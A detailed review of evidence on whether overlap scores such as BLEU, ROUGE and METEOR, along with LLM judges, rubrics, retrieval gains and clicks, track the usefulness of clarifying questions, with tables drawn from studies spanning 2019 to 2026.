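The image study had five references per image and the others had one, which should make a good question with unusual wording more likely to match a reference. But the extra references probably explain only part of the difference between the studies. Paraphrased references barely raised BLEU's correlation in Nguyen and colleagues' study, although five independently written questions would vary more than paraphrases do. People also seem to agree more on what to ask about a photo. Mostafazadeh and colleagues found that human questions about the same image shared more wording in their dataset than in two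 other sets of image questions.

The spread of quality in the sample may matter more. Suppose the overlap scores in a new sample are k times as spread out as before, but a given difference in score still predicts the same difference in rating, with the same amount of noise. The correlation then changes from r to

r′ = k · r / √(1 − r² + k² · r²)

A correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.53 if the spread of scores doubles and 0.69 if it triples, even though the score is no better at separating two similar questions. BLEU has a standard deviation of about 3 points across the 30 machine averages for images, and about 28 points when the six human averages are included.

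Mohammadshahi and colleagues chose their two question-generation models, GPT-2 and the stronger MixQG, because the models differed so much in quality. This difference probably raised the correlations too. Current models write fewer broken questions, so questions from two of them would tend to vary less in quality, and the correlation could well be lower than in these studies from 2016 to 2022.

The studies also measured different things. Answerability depends on having the right words in the question, so overlap scores have a reasonable chance of matching ratings of it. A natural question about a photo doesn't need a particular answer. Neither answerability nor naturalness is the same as usefulness to the person who needs the information. *Quantifying Human-Perceived Answer Utility in Non-factoid Question Answering* (Cambazoglu, Baranova and colleagues, 2021) measured usefulness, but for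 answers instead of questions. Twelve participants each wrote 28 questions, mostly from their own search histories, and rated the usefulness of two answers to each, one from another participant and one from Google.

For 216 questions that needed more than a simple fact, Cambazoglu and colleagues used the more useful answer as the reference and scored the other one against it. The scores' Spearman correlation with usefulness was 0.34 for ROUGE-L and METEOR, 0.38 for BLEU and 0.42 for BERTScore, which they describe as weak to moderate. The participants who wrote answers also estimated how useful their own answers would be, and those estimates correlated at only 0.16 with the askers' ratings. The two results come from different sets of answers, so they don't prove that BLEU predicts usefulness better than a person does. But they suggest caution about the usual labels for clarifying questions,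 because an annotator who grades a question as useful is also guessing what somebody else needs.

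## Whether overlap scores rank systems as human judges do

Weak correlations for single questions matter less to a developer choosing between systems by their average scores. Several papers report both overlap scores and human ratings for the same clarifying-question systems, so the two rankings can be compared. These systems date from 2019 to 2023 and are much weaker than current language models.

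### Four systems on ClariQ-FKw

Wang and colleagues published the most detailed comparison, in 2023. Five annotators graded the questions that four systems wrote for the 425 evaluation items of ClariQ-FKw. They didn't know which system had written which question, and the majority grade counted. All four systems use GPT-2 and receive the facet along with the query:

- QF-GPT, which Sekulić and colleagues designed, is GPT-2 fine-tuned on queries, facets and human questions.
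- Prompt finetuning adds a written instruction to use the facet words.
- Template-facet puts the facet words after each of eight stock openings, as in "Are you interested in population", and keeps the version that GPT-2 finds most probable.
- ZSFC+WSDM, Wang's own system, makes GPT-2 finish each of the eight openings using the facet words, without any fine-tuning. A ranking formula then picks a question in which the words of the query and the facet are close together.

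| System | Usefulness "good" | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BLEU-4, body | METEOR, body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QF-GPT | 11.5% | 12.1 | 28.6 | 31.7 | 6.7 | 20.1 |
| Prompt finetuning | 29.4% | 15.4 | 37.6 | 40.8 | 11.2 | 33.0 |
| Template-facet | 50.8% | 17.6 | 33.9 | 46.0 | 9.5 | 38.6 |
| ZSFC+WSDM | 68.9% | 18.9 | 38.5 | 44.2 | 19.0 | 43.8 |
| Kendall's τ with usefulness | | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

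Kendall's τ is calculated for systems as it is for questions. Four systems form six pairs, and BLEU-4 on full questions puts all six in the same order as the human judges, so τ is 1. ROUGE-L gets five pairs right and one wrong, placing Prompt finetuning above Template-facet, so its τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. METEOR also gets one pair wrong, placing Template-facet above ZSFC+WSDM.

Wang and colleagues report six overlap scores, including BLEU-1 to BLEU-3, each for full questions and for question bodies. Six of the twelve resulting rankings match the human ranking exactly, and the other six swap one pair of systems. Every swap involves Template-facet. Its question bodies contain only the facet words, fewer than two on average, so most have no four-word sequence that could match the reference. Removing the stock opening corrected the order of the two South Africa candidates, but it makes BLEU-4's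 ranking of these systems worse.

Four systems are too few to show much, however. They can be ranked in 24 orders, so a score unrelated to usefulness would match the human order (τ = 1) about 4% of the time and get at least five of the six pairs right (τ ≥ 0.67) one time in six. A τ of 0.67 is therefore hardly evidence, and a τ of 1 is moderate evidence. The twelve orders also add less than twelve separate tests would, because the scores all compare the same questions with the same references. With ten systems, an unrelated score would produce a τ above 0.5 or below −0.5 only about 5% of the time, but people rated only four of the 13 systems that Wang and colleagues scored.

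The size of the BLEU gap between two systems is a poor guide to the size of their gap in usefulness. ZSFC+WSDM leads Template-facet by 1.3 points on BLEU-4 and by 18 percentage points on usefulness. Prompt finetuning leads QF-GPT by the same 18 percentage points on usefulness, but by 3.3 points on BLEU-4. The usefulness figures have a margin of error of about five percentage points at most, so the differences in usefulness are real. A developer who saw only the 1.3-point BLEU gap might well decide that ZSFC+WSDM and Template-facet were equally good.

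A gap that small can also disappear when the scores come from different papers. Wang and colleagues' rebuilt version of QF-GPT scored 14.9 on BLEU-3, but Sekulić and colleagues had reported 11.9 for the original on evaluation data of the same size from the same dataset. That 3-point difference is larger than ZSFC+WSDM's 2.2-point BLEU-3 lead over Template-facet.

The annotators' instructions probably also contributed to the agreement. Annotators saw the facet and the human-written reference with each question, and were instructed to assume that the reference was always useful and natural. Several examples of good questions in the guideline have the comment "Almost the same as reference". Annotators were therefore likely to compare each question with the reference, as BLEU does, even if, as Wang and colleagues argue, they avoid the scores' bias towards facet words by judging whole sentences.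 The study is better evidence that BLEU can rank systems by how well they ask the reference question than by how much they help users.

### How stock openings change the order

Wang and colleagues also tested a baseline called Template-0, in which GPT-2 finishes the eight stock openings with nothing to make it use the facet. On full questions it scored 21.3 on BLEU-1, while GPT-2 without the openings scored 4.3. Part of that gain is genuine, because GPT-2 without an opening mostly wrote statements. But most of Template-0's score came from words that the researchers had supplied:

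| System | BLEU-1, full question | BLEU-1, body | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template-0 | 21.3 | 7.9 | 63% |
| QF-GPT | 27.8 | 16.4 | 41% |
| Template-facet | 38.6 | 25.5 | 34% |
| Prompt finetuning | 32.8 | 24.1 | 26% |
| ZSFC+WSDM | 41.8 | 38.5 | 8% |

Removing the openings lowers the weakest systems' scores by the largest share, so full-question scores make these systems look closer to the others than they are. On ROUGE-L, Template-0 is one point behind QF-GPT on full questions (27.6 against 28.6) but almost eight points behind on question bodies (10.7 against 18.4). If every system lost the same share, the openings would not affect the order.

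The openings matter even more when comparing similar systems. Wang and colleagues tried five methods for choosing among the eight questions their system generated for each item. On full questions, AutoScore, which picks the question that overlaps most with the user's query, had the best BLEU-4 score (21.6), and WSDM came fourth. On question bodies, WSDM came first and AutoScore third. The two versions of BLEU-4 rank five of the ten pairs of methods in the same order, so the τ between them is 0. Across all 13 systems it is 0.82, because most of those pairs compare a good system with a much worse one, and both versions rank the good one higher.

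Wang and colleagues trust the body scores and therefore chose WSDM, which is reasonable. But annotators graded only the WSDM version, so the human ratings can't show whether it was the best of the five. This is the kind of choice for which a developer would most want to use an automatic score.

### Pairwise votes on a template and two GPT-2 systems

In 2021, Sekulić and colleagues compared three systems. Q-GPT is GPT-2 fine-tuned to write a question from the query alone, and QF-GPT also receives the facet words. The third system is a template that puts the facet words after "Are you interested in". Three workers on Mechanical Turk saw each pair of questions and chose the more useful one. Judging by the p-values, each comparison probably used about 100 pairs.

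QF-GPT won 57% of its comparisons with Q-GPT and 60% of those with the template, and Q-GPT won 63% against the template. The human order is therefore QF-GPT, Q-GPT, template. None of the overlap scores gives that order in full:

| | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-3 | METEOR | Embedding average | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QF-GPT | 0.320 | 0.186 | 0.119 | 0.289 | 0.906 | 0.285 |
| Q-GPT | 0.316 | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0.165 | 0.862 | 0.315 |
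| Template | 0.316 | 0.169 | 0.101 | 0.212 | 0.890 | 0.394 |
| τ with usefulness | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −1 |

(The embedding average is the cosine between the two questions' average word vectors. A tie, as between two of the BLEU-1 scores, counts as neither agreement nor disagreement.)

ROUGE-L ranks the systems in the reverse of the human judges' order. An unrelated score would do that one time in six, so it could be chance, but the template's opening is a likely cause. "Are you interested in" is the most common way to begin a question in Qulac, so the template often starts with the same four words as the reference.

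The table slightly understates how well BLEU agrees with the human judges. QF-GPT's lead over Q-GPT isn't statistically significant (p = 0.19), so the only clear result from the votes is that both GPT-2 systems beat the template. BLEU-2 and BLEU-3 also rank both systems above the template, while METEOR and the embedding average wrongly rank the template above Q-GPT.

Q-GPT is at a disadvantage because it has to guess what to ask about. For a request about von Willebrand disease where the facet was symptoms, the template produced "Are you interested in symptoms?" and Q-GPT asked "Are you looking for a specific medication?" A question like that overlaps little with the reference even if it would help. Sekulić and colleagues read through the annotated questions and found that Q-GPT very often asked about a specific facet, though nobody could control which one. The formula for the expected score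 predicts the resulting loss in score for a system that picks a different facet from the reference writer.

The human judges in the two studies also disagreed about whether QF-GPT was better than a template. Sekulić's workers found QF-GPT more useful, while Wang's annotators called 50.8% of Template-facet's questions good and only 11.5% of QF-GPT's. The templates differed, since Wang's could choose among eight openings. Wang's annotators also had to judge whether a question reflected the given facet, and QF-GPT used only about a fifth of the facet words. Whether a score ranks systems as people do therefore depends on what the people had to judge. BLEU happened to match the human order of these two systems in both studies.

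### Generic questions about Amazon products

Rao and Daumé (2019), in *Answer-based Adversarial Training for Generating Clarification Questions*, found a case where BLEU gave higher scores to the less useful systems. Their models wrote questions about home and kitchen products on Amazon. One network, MLE, learned only to imitate human questions. Max-Utility was trained further with a reward for questions whose predicted answers would add useful information. In GAN-Utility, the model that gave the reward also learned to tell human questions from generated ones, which made high rewards harder to earn. The baseline used a search program called Lucene to find similar products, then randomly picked a human question about one of them.

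Crowd workers rated 300 questions from each system, five workers per question. A question counted as useful if it would help many potential buyers or belonged in the product description.

| | Useful (0 to 1) | Specific (0 to 4) | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-Utility | 0.96 | 3.52 | 15.20 | 12.82 |
| Max-Utility | 0.91 | 3.29 | 16.77 | 12.69 |
| MLE | 0.91 | 3.05 | 17.02 | 12.72 |
| Lucene | 0.68 | 2.87 | 4.26 | 10.85 |
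| Human references | 0.72 | 3.38 | – | – |

BLEU's τ with usefulness is 0.17, and the two rankings agree only in placing Lucene last. Among the three neural systems, BLEU ranks the most useful one last and exactly reverses their order on specificity. METEOR's τ with usefulness is much higher, at 0.83, but GAN-Utility leads MLE by only 0.1 METEOR points.

Rao and Daumé attribute BLEU's result to the number of references. Each product had up to ten, and at least one was likely to be generic. MLE's generic questions, such as "what is the wattage?", often matched it, while GAN-Utility's questions, such as "is this shower curtain mildew resistant?", were less likely to match any reference. Extra references usually make a score fairer to good questions with unusual wording, but here they also rewarded generic questions.

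GAN-Utility had the highest BLEU and METEOR scores on technical posts from Stack Exchange, where the subject matter made MLE's questions less generic. Nobody rated the systems' questions about these posts, because crowd workers couldn't judge such technical material.

The human references are a problem for any overlap score on this dataset. They would score 100 on BLEU against themselves, while the questions Lucene retrieves, which people wrote about other products, score 4.26. Yet workers rated the two sets almost equally useful, at 0.72 and 0.68, and rated all three neural systems more useful than either. This is partly due to how usefulness was defined, since many references mattered only to the person who asked. One reference, "i can not get the humidifier to work", is not a question. Systems that already beat the references on usefulness may not improve by becoming more similar to them.

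### Where the scores picked the right system

Majumder and colleagues (2021) provide some of the best evidence for overlap scores. Their system first works out what a product description or technical chat leaves out, compared with similar ones. BART, fine-tuned for the task, then writes a question about the missing information, and a usefulness classifier steers its choice of words. People compared this final system's questions with those of three simpler systems on each dataset:

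| Compared with | Final system more useful | Lead in BLEU-4 | Lead in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: GAN-Utility | 77% | 4.32 | 1.19 |
| Amazon: BART | 66% | 2.57 | 1.23 |
| Amazon: BART with missing information | 61% | 1.68 | 0.90 |
| Ubuntu: Transformer | 85% | 3.13 | 4.20 |
| Ubuntu: BART | 85% | 1.79 | 1.98 |
| Ubuntu: BART with missing information | 71% | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Both scores are higher for the system that people preferred in all six comparisons. On Amazon, the lead in BLEU-4 also shrinks as the human preference weakens. Nobody compared the simpler systems with each other, so the table doesn't give a complete human ranking and τ can't be calculated. BLEU-4 was less sensitive than the human judges. Its 0.48-point difference on Ubuntu isn't statistically significant, although people preferred the final system's questions 71% of the time.

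Question length may explain some of the agreement between overlap scores and human judgments. On Amazon, the final system's questions averaged 12.3 words, while BART's averaged 5.6. The human-written questions that annotators marked as useful averaged 10.8 words, and those marked as not useful averaged 8.2. Longer questions were often better, and BLEU penalizes systems whose questions are shorter than the references. BLEU wouldn't necessarily agree with human judges as well if every system wrote long questions.

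*Towards Asking Clarification Questions for Information Seeking on Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Feng, Rahmani and colleagues, 2023) adds one more pair of systems ranked by both overlap scores and people. Its dataset, ClariT, contains about 100,000 conversations in which the system has to clarify both the request and the user's circumstances. BLEU and ROUGE ranked the same system first among four. People rated only the top two, and in 100 sampled dialogues they found the first-ranked system's questions more useful 71% of the time.

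### Counting the pairs

The table below counts every pair of systems for which these studies report a human preference on usefulness, except one tie. The BLEU scores are for full questions and use the longest n-grams each paper reports.

| Study | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Sekulić and colleagues | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Rao and Daumé, Amazon | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | – |
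| Majumder and colleagues, Amazon | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – |
| Majumder and colleagues, Ubuntu | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | – |
| Feng and colleagues | 1 of 1 | – | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 18 of 21 | 18 of 20 | 6 of 10 |

BLEU and METEOR rank pairs of systems as human judges do far more often than chance or their weak correlations on single questions might suggest. One of BLEU's three mistakes is on a pair that people could barely separate (Q-GPT and QF-GPT), and the other two come from the generic questions about Amazon products.

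But 15 of the 21 pairs compare a paper's own new system with something else, and people preferred the new system every time. A rule that always picked the new system would have got all 15 right, while BLEU got 12. Researchers are also more likely to publish a system that wins on both automatic scores and human ratings, which would make the two agree more often in published papers than in ordinary development. BLEU got the other six pairs right, and this publication bias affects those less. However, two of them include Lucene, which is easy to beat, and three come from the study whose annotators saw the references.

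The agreement between overlap scores and human judges on usefulness doesn't extend to fluency. In Wang's study, QF-GPT came second on naturalness, with 59.5% of its questions rated good, but last on BLEU-4. The τ with naturalness is 0.33 for BLEU-4 and 0 for ROUGE-L and METEOR. On Ubuntu, Majumder's systems with higher BLEU-4 scores were less fluent. The two lowest-scoring neural systems had a fluency of 0.99, and the highest-scoring one had 0.83. The human references also had a fluency of 0.83, since people in technical chats don't write carefully. Majumder and colleagues suspect that their usefulness classifier caused the drop, because they had trained it without human labels for Ubuntu.

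### Current language models

The agreement in these older studies may not hold for longer questions that offer several options, which a current model could easily write. For the South Africa request, the candidate "are you looking for pictures of South Africa" scores 0.28 on BLEU-4 and 0.56 on ROUGE-L against the usual reference. If another system asks "are you looking for pictures of South Africa or would you like a map, population figures or travel advice", its question scores 0.18 and 0.34 with punctuation removed, because only 7 of its 19 words match the reference. But if the user answers by naming one of four equally likely needs, the longer question gains 2 bits of information, compared with 0.81 for the shorter one. If a difference like this held on average across a test set, the overlap scores would rank the more informative system below the other.

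That example is invented, and overlap scores might still rank two current models with similar habits correctly. But the studies from 2019 to 2023 can't show whether they would, because most of the systems they compared differed in whether they could write a complete question or use a facet they received. Current models can usually do both, so they are more likely to differ in what they ask and how many options they offer. The references may also no longer be the better questions, as *AGENT-CQ* (2024) suggests: its language-model judges rated most GPT-written questions above human-written ones.

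Researchers working with newer models have started to use other measures. He and colleagues (2026) decided against BLEU and BERTScore for ClariEdge because neither checks whether a question offers the correct options. Yang and colleagues (2026) do use embedding similarity for CLAIM, although their method has a model write several questions about different kinds of missing information before it selects one. On CLAMBER, an untrained Llama model scored higher than CLAIM-Agent on embedding similarity, but a language-model judge ranked CLAIM-Agent higher.

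A language-model judge can stand in for people only if the two agree. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images that lack necessary context, compared human and GPT-based evaluations of clarifying questions from three models. The two sets of evaluations agreed in 84% of cases, compared with about 53% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement. This supports using the judge on that dataset, but it doesn't test an overlap score or show whether the judge would rank two close systems correctly. Even occasional errors could change their order if they consistently favoured one system's style.

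A developer with two current models can check at little cost whether an overlap score ranks them as human judges do, by repeating the kind of vote that Sekulić and colleagues ran. With 100 pairs of questions, a result of 61 to 39 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the overlap score favours the model that lost the vote, the developer has a good reason not to use the score to choose between the two.

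## What retrieval, task results and users say about gold questions

A clarifying question is supposed to get an answer that helps the system with a search or task. Researchers can test whether it does by running the search or finishing the task after the user replies, whereas a vote between two questions shows only which one people prefer. They can also test the human-written reference questions this way to see whether they are worth imitating.

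### The best and worst human questions for one need

Qulac stores human answers to about 13 questions for each facet. Aliannejadi and colleagues used these answers in an "oracle" experiment. For each facet, they ran the search with each question and its answer in turn, and kept the question that put a relevant document highest in the results. A real system has to choose its question before it knows the answer, so the result is an upper limit on what one question can achieve.

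With the query alone, the top document was relevant in 19% of searches. After the best question, it was relevant in 50%, an improvement of 158%. nDCG, which compares a ranking with the ideal order and takes into account how relevant each document is, rose by 173% for the top document (nDCG@1) and by 49% for the top 20. The abstract gives "over 170%" for the improvement in how often the top document was relevant, but that figure fits nDCG@1.

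They also picked the worst question for each facet. The figures in this table are averages over conversations of different lengths, so they differ from the ones above. NeuQS is the selection model that Aliannejadi and colleagues trained.

| Question asked | Top document relevant | nDCG, top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 0.147 |
| Worst human question | 14.5% | 0.148 |
| Human question chosen by NeuQS | 26.6% | 0.186 |
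| Best human question | 38.2% | 0.208 |

The worst human questions led to a worse top result than asking nothing. Some of the gap between the best and worst questions has little to do with quality, because a question about pictures may be the best one for one user and the worst for another. Picking the extremes out of 13 outcomes also exaggerates the gap, since some of the variation is luck. But an overlap score doesn't measure this gap at all. If the worst question is the reference, a system that copies it word for word gets a perfect score.

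Search results are also a flawed measure of a question's quality. One user who searched for "sit and reach test" wanted to know how to do the test properly. NeuQS chose the question "Do you want to know how to perform this test?" and the user replied "Yes, I do." Yet the results got much worse, by as much as if the first relevant document had fallen from first place to fourth. Aliannejadi and colleagues suspect that the question didn't help the search engine because it shared no words with the description of the user's need.

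For the query "euclid", the question "Do you want a biography?" also got just a "Yes", and the results improved greatly, perhaps because relevant pages contain the word "biography". With a simple word-matching engine like their 2019 one, a question's effect on the results depends partly on whether it contains good search terms.

### GPT-4's questions against ClariQ's

Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-CQ*, compared ClariQ's human questions with questions that language models wrote for the same queries. They generated questions in four ways:

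- GPT-Baseline used a single fixed prompt.
- GPT-Temp gave GPT-4 the same query several times at rising "temperatures", a setting that makes a model's output more varied.
- GPT-Facet had GPT-3.5 list possible facets of the query, and GPT-4 then wrote a question about each.
- Llama 3.1 worked like GPT-Facet, but the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B wrote the questions.

A language model then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on relevance and on how likely they were to clarify the request, and the system kept the ten best for each query. GPT-3.5 simulated the user, given the query, the facet, the question, and randomly chosen settings for the length of its answer and how likely it was to reveal the need.

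Siro and colleagues had three copies of GPT-4o, a panel they call CrowdLLM, score every question from 1 to 10 on seven qualities. Each copy had its own prompt and temperature, to imitate a strict, a typical or a lenient crowd worker. On average, GPT-Temp's questions scored 8.4 for usefulness and the human-written questions scored 4.2.

To check the panel, Siro and colleagues recruited 30 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each of 200 sets paired a query with five questions, one from each source, and three workers ranked the questions from most to least helpful. Overall, the workers ranked GPT-Temp first and the human questions last, at an average rank of 4 out of 5. CrowdLLM's combined ranking had the same first and last places. A random ranking would match both places one time in 20.

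This agreement is at the system level only. Siro and colleagues report no correlation between the panel's scores and people's rankings for single questions. The three judges agreed closely on most qualities, but they are copies of the same model and can make the same mistakes.

The workers' ranking is therefore stronger evidence than the score of 8.4. But it doesn't show that people are bad at writing clarifying questions. Nobody asked ClariQ's writers for their single best question, and the generated questions had passed a filter that selected for clarifying potential. Siro and colleagues describe no such filter for the human questions.

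The format of the questions may explain much of the gap. About 81% of the human questions are yes-or-no questions, while 73% of GPT-Temp's offer several options. GPT-Baseline also wrote mostly yes-or-no questions (70%), and its usefulness score was about 4.6, which is 3.8 points below GPT-Temp's and hardly better than the human questions' score. The judges' preference is plausible because a question with several options can also gain more information than a yes-or-no question.

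Siro and colleagues repeated the question generation and judging on ShARC, a dataset about official rules such as who qualifies for a benefit. Questions from a GPT-5 model with varied temperature scored 9.15 on usefulness, compared with 6.92 for the human questions, but those from Qwen-3, another recent model, scored lower than the human ones. In ShARC, the missing information is usually a specific condition in a rule, and the models wrote their questions without seeing the rule. From the set-up, it seems likely that the judges didn't see it either. If so, they couldn't tell whether a question asked about a condition that mattered.

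### What happens when the reference is the weaker question

When a system's questions are worse than the human-written references, imitating the references more closely is a reasonable way to improve, and it raises the overlap score. Once the system's questions are better than the references, the differences that make them better lower the score.

The question lengths in Siro's data give an idea of the size of this penalty. Human questions average about 10 words, GPT-Baseline's 11 and GPT-Temp's 16. Suppose a generated question of average length contains an entire 10-word reference, word for word, and spends its remaining words on something else. No question of that length can score higher against that reference:

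| Source | Average length in words | Highest possible BLEU-4 | Highest possible ROUGE-L | Usefulness (CrowdLLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-Baseline | 11 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 4.6 |
| GPT-Temp | 16 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 8.4 |

Actual scores would be much lower, because a model that hasn't seen the reference won't reproduce it, and the order of the scores might also differ. But the limits alone favor GPT-Baseline over GPT-Temp, even though both the panel and the human workers preferred GPT-Temp's questions. Embedding similarity has no such fixed limit for longer questions, but it is also highest for a copy of the reference.

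### Checking the retrieval result

Siro and colleagues tested the questions in retrieval by joining each query, question and answer into one search. They ranked documents with BM25, which is a word-matching formula, and with three rankers built on the language models BERT, T5 and Llama. The table gives nDCG for the top ten documents.

| Questions from | Answers from | BM25 | BERT | T5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
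| GPT-Temp | GPT-3.5 | 0.298 | 0.498 | 0.701 | 0.704 |
| GPT-Baseline | GPT-3.5 | 0.276 | 0.462 | 0.701 | 0.693 |
| People | GPT-3.5 | 0.280 | 0.385 | 0.629 | 0.622 |
| People | People | 0.296 | 0.412 | 0.638 | 0.629 |

When GPT-3.5 answers all the questions, GPT-Temp's questions do better than the human-written ones with all four methods. Across seven measures for each method, they do better in 25 of 28 comparisons. Siro and colleagues conclude that model-written questions are better for retrieval.

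However, a GPT model may give better answers to questions from another GPT model. The human questions did better on 27 of the 28 measures when people answered them, but nobody collected human answers to the generated questions. If the human questions keep their human answers, GPT-Temp's lead shrinks to 21 of the 28 measures. With BM25, the human questions then lead to a higher share of relevant documents in the top one, five and ten results. GPT-Baseline's questions did worse than the human ones on all seven BM25 measures, even when GPT-3.5 answered both. The advantage therefore depends on how the model generates its questions and on the search method.

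Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. It can't be lower than the share of searches whose top document is relevant, because each of those searches adds 1 to both totals. But it is lower in 14 of the 16 rows that Siro and colleagues report. For GPT-Temp with BM25, for example, the MRR is 0.199 and the share is 0.377. Either the two measures used different relevance labels or different queries, or one of them is wrong.

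With BERT, the top document was relevant in 47% of searches with GPT-Temp and 19% of searches with human questions and human answers, but nDCG for that document was slightly higher with the human questions (0.392 versus 0.381). The large gap for BERT in the table is therefore weak evidence. Siro and colleagues also report no significance test between human and generated questions.

It is also unclear whether the models were given the facets. Siro and colleagues write in their description of the method that the facets are not available to the system when it writes a question, but they later write that GPT-Temp and GPT-Baseline generate questions using ClariQ's topic–facet pairs. A model given the facet would have had an advantage over ClariQ's writers, who had to find the facets themselves.

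The workers' ranking and the results with T5 and Llama still agree in direction, so it seems safer to treat a typical ClariQ reference as one acceptable question than as the ideal.

### Questions that must bring out a missing fact

People did better on a task where a question has to recover specific missing information. In *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, Toles, Huang and Yu (2025) took problems that require combining several facts, left some of the information out, and tested whether a question could recover it. People outperformed GPT-4o by a large margin, and on some measures Llama 3 8B did no better than a dummy baseline. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may have reduced the human lead.

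The results from Toles and colleagues and from Siro's panel differ but are compatible. A judge who sees only a query can reward a question for sounding helpful and covering several possibilities, but when the question has to recover a particular fact, it fails if it misses that fact, however much else it covers. Human references may therefore be better targets in legal or technical advice, where the writer knows what is missing, than in open-ended search.

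Measuring recovered information also gives a model credit for a question that is better than the human one. Toles and colleagues had Llama write questions and trained it on those that passed a filter. This raised information recovery by 27.6% without hand-labelled questions. The measure is difficult to apply to a query like "dinosaur" because somebody first has to decide which information is missing, and that differs from user to user.

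### Expert rubrics and medical records

If overlap scores are a poor guide to what a question achieves, a natural alternative is to score the qualities that experts consider important. Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, tested this on a large scale. In American hospitals, documentation specialists send doctors written questions when a medical record has gaps. Cohen and colleagues automated the process for 3,000 real primary-care visits:

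1. A language model drafts a clinical note, or a list of billing codes for the diagnoses, from a transcript of the visit.
2. It asks one question of at most 20 words about something missing or uncertain.
3. A simulated doctor, who has access to the correct record, answers in at most five words.
4. The model revises its draft, and the researchers measure how much closer it is to the correct record.

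They allowed up to five questions per visit and collected 21,309 exchanges. The codes improved much more than the notes. With five questions, the F1 score for the codes rose from 31.4 to 44.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. The first question alone raised it to 38.7. The share of facts that the notes covered rose from 46.9% to 48.8%.

Clinical experts helped to design five rubrics for the questions, and a language model scored every question on each of them from 0 to 5. Cohen and colleagues then correlated those scores with the change in the draft after that exchange:

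| | Pearson correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Confidence of the simulated doctor's answer | 0.164 |
| Cognitive load (how hard the question is to answer) | 0.072 |
| Redundancy (how far the draft already implies the answer) | −0.054 |
| Criticality (how much the gap matters clinically) | 0.052 |
| Answerability from the visit | 0.023 |
| Specificity | 0.005 |

The highest correlation, 0.164, is for the answer, which a system doesn't yet have when it chooses a question. The best rubric reaches only 0.072. At that level, on the same bell-curve assumption as before, the higher-scoring of two questions would be the more helpful one about 52% of the time. Weak correlation with results therefore also affects scores that don't use overlap. BLEU's correlations in the earlier studies aren't directly comparable with these, because they are correlations with human ratings, which are probably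 easier to predict than a change in a medical record.

The correlation is weak partly because it pools two tasks with different needs. When Cohen and colleagues stopped the process at the first question above a certain difficulty, simple recall questions gave the notes nearly all of their gain. The codes kept improving with harder questions, which asked the doctor to make fine distinctions, such as left or right side.

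The outcome also depended on how the model used the answer. About 9% of exchanges made the draft worse. In 40% of these, the answer contained nothing new, but the model rewrote the draft anyway and introduced errors. In 39%, the question asked for something already settled. A score based only on the question could not predict the first kind of failure, so even a perfect measure of question quality would have a limited correlation with the outcome.

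One model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the records, asked and answered the questions, scored them and evaluated the results, and no human checked its judgments. The simulated doctor also knew the correct record, which a busy real doctor may not remember. The correlations might differ with real doctors, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be much higher.

### What people click on

Search engines can observe how users respond to a clarifying question. Bing sometimes shows a "clarification pane", a question with up to five clickable answers. *Online and Offline Evaluation in Search Clarification* (Tavakoli, Trippas and colleagues, 2023) compared clicks on these panes with ratings by crowd workers. The study used 306 queries from the MIMICS-Duo dataset, each with at least three panes. Workers rated the panes from 1 to 5 on overall quality, coverage of the query's possible meanings,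 and other criteria.

The pane that workers rated highest was also the most clicked one for 48% to 57% of queries, depending on the label, compared with 31% for a random choice. The labels for coverage and overall quality did best. None of the labels did significantly better than chance on the measures that also depend on how many clicks a pane received or how the other panes ranked.

Tavakoli and colleagues conclude that ratings can identify the most engaging pane, although even that result is uncertain. When the pane a label rates highest is also the most clicked, the label gets full marks on both accuracy and nDCG@1, so its nDCG@1 should be at least as high as its accuracy. But for overall quality, nDCG@1 is 0.433 and accuracy is 0.562, and nDCG@1 is also lower than accuracy for the other four labels. The two measures may treat tied ratings differently, and ties are common on a five-point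 scale. If the accuracy figure counts a tie as a success, it overstates how well the labels identify the most engaging pane.

Over 95% of the panes use the same question, "Select one to refine your search", so the workers' ratings and the users' clicks were mostly responses to the answer options. The options may matter more than the wording around them. For these panes, an overlap score on the question alone would be nearly constant, even though users' clicks varied.

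A click also doesn't prove that a pane helped, since the options may only have caught the user's attention. In MIMICS-Click, a larger dataset from Bing, only about 17% of query-pane pairs received any clicks.

### Feeling understood and getting a better answer

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on how clarifying questions affect the people who answer them. The 180 participants used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and used the replies in its answer. For the other half, it answered immediately, using randomly chosen preferences.

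| Average rating, 1 to 7 | With questions | Without questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant understood what mattered to me | 5.4 | 4.9 | 0.020 |
| I was satisfied with the assistant | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.043 |
| The response gave me useful information | 5.6 | 5.4 | 0.15 |

People who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they didn't find the responses significantly more useful. With 90 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about half a point in usefulness. They also requested fewer changes because of their preferences (11% of responses, against 19%), so the questions probably made the responses fit better.

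The participants rated the questions highly, at 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. Such ratings are the usual evidence that a clarifying question is useful, but here the difference in how useful people found the response was small and uncertain.

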